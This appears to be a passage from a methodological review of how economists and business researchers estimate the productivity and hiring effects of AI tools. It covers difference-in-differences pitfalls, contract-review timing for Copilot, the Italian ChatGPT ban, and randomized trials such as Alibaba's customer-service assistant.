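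Neither researcher gives separate figures for AI tools, but a company's AI rollout can easily have all three features. Call-centre agents join and leave. A firm that likes the assistant buys licences for everybody, which leaves no never-treated group. The pilot team may have had the tool for months before the evaluation's records begin. Proserpio adds that firms' data often cover a short period with few start dates, and that early adopters of a feature may gain more or less from it than late ones. The business figures are therefore probably a better guide to AI rollouts than the economics figures, despite the smaller sample.

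### How serious are negative weights?

Chiu, Lan and colleagues tried to reproduce 64 political science studies from three leading journals and succeeded with 49 (*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, 2023; published in the *American Political Science Review* in February 2026). Imputation never reversed the sign of an original estimate, but in three studies at least one of the six newer estimators did. In one of those three, the reversed estimate was statistically significant.

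More often, results lost statistical significance. Only one of the 49 main results was insignificant with TWFE, compared with 12 with imputation. Most of those 12 had been close to the threshold, so a slightly smaller estimate or a slightly larger standard error was enough. Effect sizes also changed considerably in some studies, ranging from a quarter of the original to more than double. Only 13 of the studies had a staggered rollout, as AI tools usually do, and in more than half of all the studies the treatment could switch off again.

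Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, had already argued that the worry about negative weights was "perhaps" exaggerated. They don't think such weights alone disqualify an estimator, because statisticians accept them elsewhere, as in some smoothing methods, and every method for panel data relies on approximations. The newer estimators let a tool's effect differ without limit between teams and months but still require parallel trends, a combination Arkhangelsky and Imbens find inconsistent. Teams without the tool also go through unrecorded changes, such as a new manager or a new product. If the effects of those changes vary as freely as the tool's effect, parallel trends is unlikely to hold.

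They add that negative weights need not be a problem when adoption dates are random. Random dates help if some teams gain more than others, because chance spreads those teams across the start dates, but not if gains grow with experience, as in the two-team example.

Arkhangelsky and Imbens still advise against using TWFE routinely, and they prefer methods that relax the parallel trends assumption itself. One of these is synthetic control, which compares the treated unit with a weighted mix of untreated units that closely tracked it before the launch.

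The two sides disagree less than it seems. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille proved that TWFE can give a negative estimate even when every effect is positive, and the counts of published papers measure how often this problem changes results. It seldom overturns a significant result in economics, and may do so more often in business research. Hull declines to say whether the rates are low enough to ignore, but notes that the newer estimators are usually easy to run. The weights in a firm's own regression matter more to it than the average across other studies.

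### What agreement between estimators cannot show

TWFE, group-time averages and imputation all assume parallel trends, so they can agree on a wrong answer when that assumption fails. Suppose management gives a team an assistant that has no effect, but the team was about to improve by 3 cases a week anyway, while the comparison team stays level. With a single launch and one period before and one after, all three methods estimate a gain of 3 cases a week. Hull would count this as perfect agreement. Likewise, the model's "wrong sign" means a sign that differs from that of the newer method's underlying value, which is the true effect only if parallel trends holds.

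Data from before a launch give some indication of how often the parallel-trends assumption fails. If the groups were changing alike and nobody reacted early, their average difference in the months before launch should be statistically significant only about 5% of the time. In Proserpio's event studies, which come from only about ten papers, it was significant about a quarter of the time with TWFE, and switching to a newer method barely changed that.

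Chiu and colleagues consider parallel trends and a lack of data to be bigger threats than negative weights. Only a few of their 49 studies showed clear signs that the groups were already diverging before treatment. But when they allowed for departures from parallel trends that were modest relative to those seen before treatment, they could no longer rule out an effect of zero in most of the studies. The original findings may still be true, but the data were too limited to distinguish a real effect from a small difference in trends.

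## What can be learned when firms and workers choose when to adopt AI?

Managers who decide which team gets an AI tool first usually have some idea of how each team is about to perform, and workers who can choose when to start using a tool may start when a big project begins. The start date then depends on the results people expected even without the tool, so the parallel trends assumption fails.

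Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, breaks the problem into parts. With one start date, the DiD estimate for the first period of use is

DiD estimate = ATT + δ − φ

Here δ is how much more the treated group would have improved than the untreated group if neither group had the tool. φ is how much expecting the tool had already changed the treated group's results in the last period before launch. The records give only the sum on the left, not the individual terms on the right. Fenaroli proves that without limits on δ and φ, the data are consistent with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

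The newer estimators remove the forbidden comparisons but not δ, and more data only makes the estimate of the effect plus δ more precise. To limit δ, researchers need something else, such as a start date that people's expectations didn't influence, which a procurement cycle might set, or an argument about how large δ could plausibly be.

### Adopting during a boom or after a slump

Between 1917 and 1940, many American cities replaced telephone operators with automatic exchanges. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora, 2026) re-examines a study by Feigenbaum and Gross of how this change affected young women's employment as operators. Operator employment in cities about to automate was already rising relative to other cities. If that trend would have continued without automation, δ is positive and DiD understates how many jobs automation removed. With a tool meant to raise output, the same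 pattern would make DiD overstate the gain.

The economist Orley Ashenfelter described the opposite case in 1978. The earnings of people who joined job-training programmes had fallen just before they enrolled, a pattern now known as Ashenfelter's dip. After a temporary fall, earnings tend to recover even without training, so an evaluator can mistake the recovery for an effect of the training.

The same thing can happen in a call centre. Suppose a bad month leaves a team 8 cases a week below its usual level, and the shortfall then halves each month. Management orders an assistant, which arrives two months later and has no effect. The shortfall is 4 cases a week in the month before launch and 2 in the first month of use, so DiD estimates a gain of 2 cases a week. A tool with no effect can therefore appear to help whether it is adopted during a boom or after a slump.

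### Testing trends and limiting their violations

Researchers usually check whether trends differed before launch. In the call-centre example, the team had already recovered 4 cases before the assistant arrived, which would be a warning.

The test often misses such warnings when the data are noisy. Suppose the adopters' output is growing 2 percentage points a month faster than everyone else's, and the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 2 points. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. After six months of use, the same drift would have added about 12 points to the estimated effect. Jonathan Roth documented in 2022 that relying on a passed test also distorts results, because among designs with a real drift, those that pass tend to be the ones where chance hid it.

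Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed in 2023 to use the earlier months to limit how large the violation of parallel trends could be after launch, instead of using them as a pass-or-fail test. Their method assumes that this violation is at most M times the largest one seen before launch. If the DiD estimate is 5 cases and the largest earlier violation is 2, then, ignoring sampling error, the effect lies in the range 5 ± 2M. When M is 1, the range is 3 to 7. It first includes zero when M reaches 2.5, which is called the breakdown value. A higher breakdown value means a more robust result, provided that violations before launch are a fair guide to those after it. If a capable new manager starts on the same day as the assistant, the earlier months may show no violation at all, and the method then makes no allowance for the manager's effect, however large M is.

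Anticipation complicates this because a fall in adopters' output just before launch could come from saving up work for the assistant or from a real difference in trends, and the earlier records look the same in both cases. Suppose the estimate is again 5, and the adopters' output fell by 3 relative to the others just before launch. If they were saving up work, φ is −3, and with no other trend difference the true effect is 2. If the fall was a real difference in trends, the effect with M at 1 could be anywhere from 2 to 8.

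Fenaroli's method allows for anticipation and trend violations together and shows which combinations would overturn a conclusion. One application examines American drug spending after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover prescriptions. The government had announced the change two years ahead, so people could delay buying medicine until they were covered. Once the analysis allows for this, smaller trend violations would overturn the conclusion that coverage raised spending, but the conclusion still holds if violations are no larger than the worst one seen beforehand.

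### Control variables that hide the trend

Analysts often compare teams or firms of similar size to make parallel trends more plausible, but this can hide differences in trends before adoption. The telephone study's published analysis adjusted for each city's population and number of employed young women, measured in the same census year as operator employment. A growing city hires more operators and also gains residents, so comparing cities with equal populations removes some of the growth that the pre-launch check is supposed to detect.

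Arora shows how much the timing of controls matters. Without controls, the two pre-automation coefficients are −0.31 and −0.21, which reflects the rise in operator jobs before automation. The published controls shrink them to −0.13 and −0.06. When the same controls are measured in 1910, before any of the periods being checked, the coefficients are −0.31 and −0.20. The breakdown value is 2.15 with the published controls and 0.70 with the 1910 controls. Automation still appears to have cut operator jobs, but the result is about a third as robust as the published controls suggested. Of 90 recent economics articles that adjust for changing characteristics, 77 measured at least one of them too late. An evaluator who matches teams on their headcount in the month an AI tool arrives would make the same mistake.

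The tool can also change the control variable. Developers who get a coding agent may move to newer projects, for example, where work goes faster. Comparing only developers on the same kind of project would distort the estimate of the agent's effect. The standard advice is to drop such a variable, but Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, point out that this assumes the control was never needed. If output grows faster on new projects with or without AI, leaving out the project type brings back the bias that the control was meant to remove.

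They offer two alternatives. Under certain conditions, the analyst can control for only the variable's value before treatment. Otherwise, the analyst can estimate what the variable would have been without treatment and adjust for that. When they applied these methods to workers who had lost their jobs, with occupation as the affected variable, the estimated loss of earnings was roughly 30% smaller than with either traditional approach. A value from just before launch may be good enough for estimating the effect but still hide a pre-trend, so checking for pre-trends may require an older measurement.

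### Developers who chose coding agents

In early 2026 Microsoft's engineers could use two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A developer types a request in a terminal, and the agent edits files and runs commands to carry it out. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied who adopted the agents and what happened to the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have become part of the product). This number is a flawed measure of output because one change may be worth far more than another.

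Adopters differed systematically from other engineers. Among engineers who could start using Copilot CLI, the odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it. The odds were 82% higher when the engineer's own manager had. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds than those who had created none. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less. Some of the peer effect may only reflect similar engineers working together.

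To estimate the effect on output, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January with engineers who never used either. They sorted the non-users at random into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. They then fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data to predict the adopters' output from a combination of the ten series, much like a synthetic control. From 5 January to 29 April, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the model predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the difference is within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign of a novelty effect wearing off.

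Self-selection could still explain part of the gain. The first engineers to use the agents may have been starting coding-heavy projects in January, or may have been more eager to work in new ways. Engineers counted as non-users only if they used neither agent for the whole period. An engineer who moved to planning work in January would have merged less code and had little reason to open a coding agent, so this rule may have selected people whose output was falling.

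Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the model with a false launch date of 6 October 2025 and estimated an effect of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. This makes a large earlier drift unlikely, but the test can't detect a change that began in January. They also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools, and found 50% more merged pull requests in weeks with at least five days of use. They treat this as an association, because the engineers may have had different work in those weeks. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

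At a second company, a mid-sized software firm, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. The engineers used Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the firm until April 2026, when pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level.

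The early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied the average user's output by 1.46 by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as developers adopted AI, and the rest grew with the amount of code they had written with it. The evidence for the second part is weaker, because productive developers also build up AI use faster.

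Estimates of a single average effect of adoption vary a great deal with the method:

| Method | Estimated rise in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Developer intercepts and one before-and-after term for the mandate | 42% |
| Developer and month intercepts (TWFE) | 22% |
| Group-time averages | 18%, not significant |
| Imputation | 14%, significant only at the 10% level |

He and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate the effect because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. But both methods allow for effects that grow over time, so they would understate this one only if AI had also raised the output of the developers who serve as controls. That may have happened, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded AI use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as made with AI. However, the 22% may be too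 high, because a developer counts as using AI only in months with logged use. Someone who spends most of a month in meetings writes little code and may not use AI, so AI use and output would be correlated even if the tools had no effect.

None of the differences in the months before adoption was statistically significant, but the estimates ranged up to about 13%, as large as the jump on adoption, so the check could easily have missed a drift that matters. The main remaining threat is that the keenest developers may have adopted AI and changed their working habits in the same month. When He and colleagues looked for signs of this, they found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. They also found that pull requests got larger, whereas splitting work to meet the target would be expected to make them smaller. They consider the direction of the effect better established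 than its size.

Open-source projects offer many more adopters, but researchers know less about them. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, dated each project's adoption from its first pull request by a coding agent, usually in spring or summer 2025. They matched each project to others with the same main language and similar past activity, then used the imputation method. Where agents were the first visible AI tool, monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 36.3%. Where developers had already used AI in their code editors, commits rose by 3.1%, though the margin of error includes a gain of about 23%. These projects were also more popular and busier, so earlier AI use may not explain the smaller gain.

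The biggest threat here is how the study selected projects. Each treated project needed at least ten agent pull requests in total, which excluded any project that tried an agent twice and then became inactive. The rule favours projects that stayed active after adoption, and matching on earlier activity can't correct for that. Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted for each project's lines of code and number of contributors in the same month as the outcome. Lines of code is a bad control because an agent that adds code changes it directly. They report some significant differences before adoption in code complexity and in warnings from automated code checks, but no sustained trend.

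### Firms that bought AI early

Studies of whole firms cover more of the economy, but most of their data predate chatbots. Vu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Waiting for Takeoff*, compared Canadian firms that adopted AI in 2020 or 2021 with firms that still had none by the end of 2021. The adopters were 10 to 35% more productive in the years studied, both before and after adoption.

Vu and colleagues found no clear evidence that adopting AI made productivity grow faster. Their DiD estimate for 2022 shows slower growth among adopters, while their other models show no significant difference. These results are inconclusive because adopters' productivity had grown significantly faster than other firms' in 2017, before any adopter reported using AI. The interval for 2018 is wide enough to include a lead twice that size. The margins of error are also calculated from only three groups of firms, sorted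 by size, which makes even the significant results unreliable. The main threat to a causal interpretation is still that the two groups' productivity trends may have differed for reasons other than AI, especially as the firms adopted it during the pandemic.

Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, found a more positive result for listed American companies. They combined records of when firms first installed AI products, mainly machine-learning software, with data on patents filed from 2011 to 2021. Their stacked DiD compares 518 adopters with firms that had not yet adopted or never did. Three years after adoption, adopters were filing about 19.1% more patents than would be expected from the comparison, and the two groups showed no significant differences before adoption.

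But a new chief executive who wants more innovation might both buy AI software and expand research. The adopters did increase their research spending, which is as consistent with this explanation as with a real effect of AI. Acharya and colleagues therefore used each firm's 2010 hiring links with universities strong in AI as an instrument, and the results held up. However, graduates of those universities may help a firm invent things in other ways, and controlling for links with the top ten universities only partly addresses this problem.

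AI seems to have lowered productivity in American manufacturing at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from Census Bureau surveys, using three methods. Among plants with similar technology, management and staff in 2021, those with AI use one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of around 2%. The third method gave a loss of 44%. Its instrument was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, so the figure applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The figure is also valid only if AI expertise has no other link with productivity, which is hard to guarantee when managers reported their expertise and their AI use in the same survey.

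Better-run firms tend to adopt technology early, which would normally make AI's effects look better than they are, so the losses found with all three methods deserve attention. McElheran and colleagues attribute these losses to reorganizing production. Plants that used more AI held more unfinished goods and bought more robots, and older plants gave up management practices that had worked well.

Manufacturers that used AI by 2017 grew faster than other manufacturers from 2017 to 2021 in jobs, sales and output per worker. This comparison includes only firms that survived, so if the adopters with the worst losses closed, the average for the rest would look better even if no firm had improved. Firms could also show a loss followed by faster growth if they turned to AI during a temporary slump and then recovered. In the 2021 survey, plants' earlier growth and productivity had either no significant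 relationship with AI use or a negative one, so the data don't rule out such a slump.

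## When is the timing of adoption close to chance?

Sometimes a contract, a company schedule or a regulator sets the date when people gain or lose an AI tool, for reasons unrelated to how they are about to perform. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such dates in the contracts of GitHub, whose platform companies use to store and review code. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

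In January 2023 GitHub began selling its Copilot assistant to large organizations. This early version answered questions in a chat window and suggested code as developers typed. At large firms, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers usually have to approve such software before developers can install it. Getting them together for one product takes effort, but they already met at regular intervals to review the firm's contract for GitHub's main platform. Even before Copilot went on sale to firms, the share of customers adding platform licences rose from about 10% to 40% in the two months around a review.

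Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records of December 2022, a month before the launch. They followed 5,414 firms until June 2025, combining GitHub's sales records with hiring data, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. They used the imputation method to compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. Before the launch, hiring had risen and then slowed more sharply at firms that eventually bought Copilot than at those that didn't, so comparing buyers with non-buyers would have been misleading.

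### From a contract review to the effect of Copilot

A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers (people who build, test, secure or support software). The 7.6% difference is the intention-to-treat effect (ITT) of reaching a review. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives the Wald ratio, which estimates the local average treatment effect (LATE) of adopting Copilot.

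Suppose 100 firms have had their review and 100 similar firms are waiting. After a year, 60 of the reviewed firms and 40 of the waiting ones have Copilot. If a review never discourages a firm from buying, then in each group 40 firms would have Copilot with or without a review, 40 would not have it in either case, and 20, whom economists call compliers, would have it only if reviewed. If a review affects hiring only through Copilot, the compliers account for the whole gap in hiring between the two groups. An average fall of 0.08 across all 100 reviewed firms then means an average fall of 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40 among the compliers.

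With the published figures, however, dividing 7.6 by 20 gives 38%, while Raymond and Dillon report 29%. Part of the difference comes from the units. Their regression averages changes in the natural logarithm of hires, so the division has to be done in logarithms and the result converted to a percentage. Small changes look almost the same on both scales, so −0.079 in logarithms is a fall of 7.6%, but −0.409 is a fall of 34%, because e to the power −0.409 is about 0.66. The rest of the difference arises because the 29% comes from a separate analysis of quarterly data, in which the numerator and denominator both differ slightly.

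| Data, one year after review | Effect on log hires | Effect on adoption | Wald ratio | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | −0.079 | 0.193 | −0.409 | −34% |
| Quarterly | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.340 | −29% |

The 29% estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The effect of a review on hiring is statistically significant in the monthly data after a year, but not in the quarterly data. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore moderate, and the size of Copilot's effect is much less certain.

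The ratio also assumes that Copilot's effect doesn't depend on how long a firm has had it. In the invented example, the review may have led some of the 40 firms that would have bought Copilot anyway to buy it months earlier. These firms aren't among the 20 compliers, but if Copilot's effect grows with time, their earlier purchases widen the hiring gap and the ratio overstates the effect on the compliers. The ratios for the four quarters after the review lie between −0.34 and −0.47 and show no growth, but they are too noisy to establish whether the effect grows.

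### Could a review affect hiring in another way?

Review dates were fixed in advance but weren't random. GitHub's sales staff earn more from bigger contracts, so they had signed up the largest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews stayed in the same months. Firms with a review in the first half of 2023 were therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation larger than the rest, but they had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of software engineers. Allowing hiring trends to differ by firm size and industry barely changed the estimates.

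Firms also don't seem to have timed their purchases around an approaching review. About 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month until the review month, when the rate jumped. If many had been waiting for the review, the rate should have dropped beforehand.

It is harder to check that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. A contract review might coincide with the annual budget, when firms also decide how many people to hire. To test this, Raymond and Dillon moved every review date back by a year, to a time before firms could buy Copilot, and found no significant change in technical hiring after the false dates. But their data for this test end in December 2022 and cover only two quarters after the false dates, while most of the decline after the real reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. The second-quarter estimates are −0.033 for the false reviews and −0.050 for the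 real ones, and neither is clearly different from zero, so the test would probably have missed a budget effect large enough to matter.

The months just before the real reviews are more informative. Contracts come up for review about once a year, so these months are also the eleventh and twelfth after the previous review. If hiring regularly fell at that point in the cycle, it should have been low, but it was slightly higher than expected. The earlier data are less reassuring. Hiring was 4 to 5% lower in the two quarters before the false review dates, although the estimates for the period before those dates aren't jointly significant.

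A general hiring freeze would probably have affected accountants too, but accountant hiring showed no decline after a review, and almost all the firms employed some accountants. The cut could still have been confined to the technology budget, but the pattern within technical jobs makes that less likely. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read old job descriptions and estimate how much of each job was coding, which averaged 47% for software engineers and 7% for systems engineers. Junior hiring fell more in roles with more coding, by about 7% for each standard deviation, while experienced hiring showed no such pattern. This estimate is much more precise than the estimate of the overall decline, and a general technology cut wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern.

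Raymond and Dillon also can't easily rule out that the review itself affects hiring. At a review, GitHub's sales representatives meet the customer and discuss new features. A manager who leaves convinced that AI will soon write most routine code might hire fewer junior programmers even if the firm doesn't buy Copilot. The checks using accountants and false dates wouldn't detect this, and the fall in hiring would appear in the same junior coding jobs where Raymond and Dillon found it. They acknowledge that their estimates can't separate productivity gains from managers' expectations of AI.

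### Which firms does the 29% describe?

The estimate describes the compliers, about a fifth of the sample. It leaves out firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review and firms that still didn't have it a year after their review. All the firms were already GitHub customers with headquarters in the Americas or Europe. On average, they had about 8,300 employees and were 47 years old.

Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the firms in the sample fell by 29%, which happens to match the estimated effect of Copilot. Copilot explains 19% of that fall if it reduced hiring only at the compliers, and 51% if every buyer reacted as the compliers did. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the people these firms didn't hire found jobs elsewhere.

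The firms slowed their hiring. Departures didn't change significantly, although the data can't rule out a rise of up to about 12%. These results cover Copilot from 2023 to mid-2025, and coding agents that carry out whole tasks could have different effects.

### Rollouts on the employer's schedule

When an employer sets the order of a rollout, workers can't choose their start dates. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a European financial-services company that used AI to train its call-centre agents. Trainers had previously picked three of an agent's calls to discuss in each one-to-one session. The new software analysed every call and showed the trainer its topic, how long the customer spent on hold and how the agent spoke. The agents never used the software. In February 2023 the company decided which teams would go first,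 and the trainers of two of its five teams received the data in May and July.

The average call became about 60 seconds shorter, or roughly 9%. Newer agents improved by 17% and longer-serving ones by 7%. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, but the increase is only marginally significant. The design is stronger because agents couldn't opt out of the training and the company assigned incoming calls to them at random, so they couldn't improve their times by picking easy ones.

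Its weakness is the small number of teams. The data cover about 150 agents and more than 180,000 calls, but five teams can fill a May slot and a July slot in only 20 ways. Even if the company had chosen the teams at random, a useless tool would have had a 1-in-20 chance of going to the teams that made it look best. Each team also had its own trainer throughout, so if one of the two trainers was improving anyway, the estimated effect of the software would include that improvement.

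Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used a larger staggered rollout in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). It covered 5,172 customer-support agents, according to *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025). Ni and colleagues report that the agents gave technical support to business customers, and that an assistant built on a GPT model increased the number of problems they resolved per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, and average customer satisfaction changed little. Agents with two months in the job and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. These were different people, and some weaker agents may have left before six months, which would make the newcomers' performance more impressive.

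### Sudden loss of access

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access on 28 April. The timing of the ban was unrelated to events in Italian software development, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in other countries. Two teams did this using public GitHub activity and got conflicting results.

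*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ban, Italians' output of code and new projects was 6.4% lower than if it had followed the trend in the other two countries. It was 15.2% lower among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced developers, defined as the half with accounts from 2017 or later, became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have distracted these developers, or that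 they may have been losing time to its mistakes.

The length of the study can't explain why Bonabi and colleagues found a drop in output just after the ban and Kreitmeir and Raschky didn't. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the real effect, but they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The two teams used different comparison countries and different measures of output, and it isn't clear which choice matters.

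Both studies include tens of thousands of developers, but only one country lost access. The reported margins of error treat developers as separate cases, so they don't allow for anything else that affected Italians in the same weeks. Bonabi and colleagues found significant falls only in the first week of the ban, which led up to Easter, and the fourth, which included the Italian public holiday on 25 April. They adjusted for the number of working days in each country, but not for people taking extra days off around a holiday.

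Some Italians also evaded the ban, which would make the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT too small. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this problem by looking at the first week alone, when they expected few people to have a VPN, but the jump in searches came within days. Neither team knows which developers had been using ChatGPT, so both lack the denominator for a Wald ratio and can estimate only an ITT.

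*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) has a more convincing comparison group. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies, so news about a company affected both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones, and accuracy fell. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text, as one would expect if the ban was the cause.

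Outages happen repeatedly and don't depend on events in a single country. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to study the stock market. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches. Outages might be more common when big news sends many people to ChatGPT at once, and that news could also affect trading. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar fall of 5.6% in trading by private investors, and the result held without days that had company news or major economic announcements. Some of these investors may only have delayed their trades until the service was back.

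Losing a tool may not exactly reverse the effect of gaining it. Suppose an agent solves 10 cases a day before getting an assistant and 12 with it. If the assistant has taught the agent better ways to handle customers, output may fall only to 11 during an outage, and an outage study would measure half the original gain. If the agent has fallen out of practice, output may drop to 9, and the study would overstate the gain.

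There is some evidence of lasting learning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, agents who followed the assistant's suggestions more often learned faster, and that this showed even when the tool was unavailable. The Italian ban points the other way for beginners, whose output hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. In the whole Italian sample, code reviews and discussions rose to 9.6% above their pre-ban level after the tool returned, so restoring access didn't simply reverse the ban's effects.

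People who expect a tool to return soon can postpone work until it does, and their employers have little reason to reorganize. Raymond and Dillon's estimates for technical hiring didn't turn clearly negative until about five months after a contract review, so a four-week ban could not have revealed that effect.

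## What have randomized trials in firms found?

When a firm assigns a tool by lottery, researchers can compare workers with and without it in the same workplace over the same weeks. A ban or an outage takes the tool from everyone affected at once, so researchers have to find a comparison group elsewhere. Most of the large lotteries ran between late 2022 and 2025, and workers in them used chat assistants and code suggestions, not the agents that firms deploy today. Most lotteries assigned access to a tool, but the most recent assigned only advice about using one.

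### Faster chats, but no more problems solved

Alibaba ran its trial from 23 January to 19 February 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site. It randomly assigned 2,895 of the 5,940 agents to get the assistant, and the other 3,045 worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. Customers reached these agents only after a chatbot had failed to resolve their issue, most often a refund, and agents typically handled two or three chats at once. On an average working day, an agent with access used a suggestion in 28.7% of chats, usually without editing it.

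Ni and colleagues compared how the two groups changed from the four weeks before the launch to the four weeks after. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster. Whole chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. The average rating rose by 0.042 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.08, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%.

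About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and access to the assistant did not change this. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about half a percentage point. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer customers stayed the same. For example, an assistant can help an agent explain quickly and politely that a refund needs the seller's approval, but it can't approve the refund.

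These are all effects of having access (ITT). For the effect of use (LATE), Ni and colleagues divided each one by how much access raised use. When they ran the ratings regression with the share of chats that used a suggestion as the outcome, access raised that share by 0.228. The LATE on ratings is therefore

0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184

Dividing by the 28.7% instead, which gives 0.146, would be a mistake because that average covers every working day, whereas the rating effect comes only from days on which at least one customer left a rating. Those are probably the busier days, and agents used the assistant less when they were busy. The average across all chats, which gives busy days more weight, was only 21.5%. For outcomes that Alibaba recorded every day, such as chat length, the divisor is 0.254.

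Few agents went from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all, so the estimate of 0.184 depends on suggestions helping as much in the last chat of the day as in the first. The estimate's 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.34.

### Did the best agents get worse?

Ni and colleagues also split the agents into fifths by their average rating before the trial and estimated the effect of access for each fifth. Access seemed to help the lowest-rated agents enormously and to harm the highest-rated ones. The table compares these estimates with how much the ratings of agents with access changed over the same period.

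| Agents, by rating before the trial | Estimated effect of access on ratings | Change in ratings of agents with access |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | +0.80 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | −0.16 |

The two columns are suspiciously alike. Agents had about 37 ratings each in the four weeks before the trial, and single ratings vary so much that an average of 37 has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The lowest fifth therefore includes many agents who had an unlucky month and whose ratings would have recovered with or without an assistant. Similarly, the highest fifth includes some agents who had a lucky month and whose ratings would probably have fallen, an effect known as regression to the mean.

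Comparing agents with and without access within the same fifth would remove the problem, because both groups recover alike. But the regression Ni and colleagues describe has an intercept for each agent and each day, with no separate change over time for each fifth. It therefore attributes to the assistant a recovery that weak agents would have had anyway. The effect sizes also look wrong. The LATE for the lowest fifth is 2.14 points, which would take an agent from 2.2 to 4.3, past the average of the best group.

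The other evidence of harm to top performers is less exposed to this problem, because Ni and colleagues did not rank the agents on these measures. When agents in the highest fifth had access to the assistant, their customers came back with the same issue 0.9 percentage points more often, while the other four groups showed no significant change. Top agents who used the assistant also took about 9% longer to reply and seem to have spent more time in their other open chats. Ni and colleagues suggest the tool interrupted a routine that had worked well. This may be right, but the effect on repeat contacts is small and was significant in only one of the five groups, so harm to top performers is plausible but not established.

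### Time saved and work produced

Most office jobs don't produce a rating or a duration for each piece of work, as customer service does, so *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) looked at how office workers spent their time. The study tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs that can summarize an email thread or draft a reply. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms took part in a six-month trial with 7,137 workers, half of whom got a licence by lottery. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms.

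The firms joined on different dates, but each firm's control group started on the same day as its treatment group, so the forbidden comparisons of an ordinary staggered rollout don't arise.

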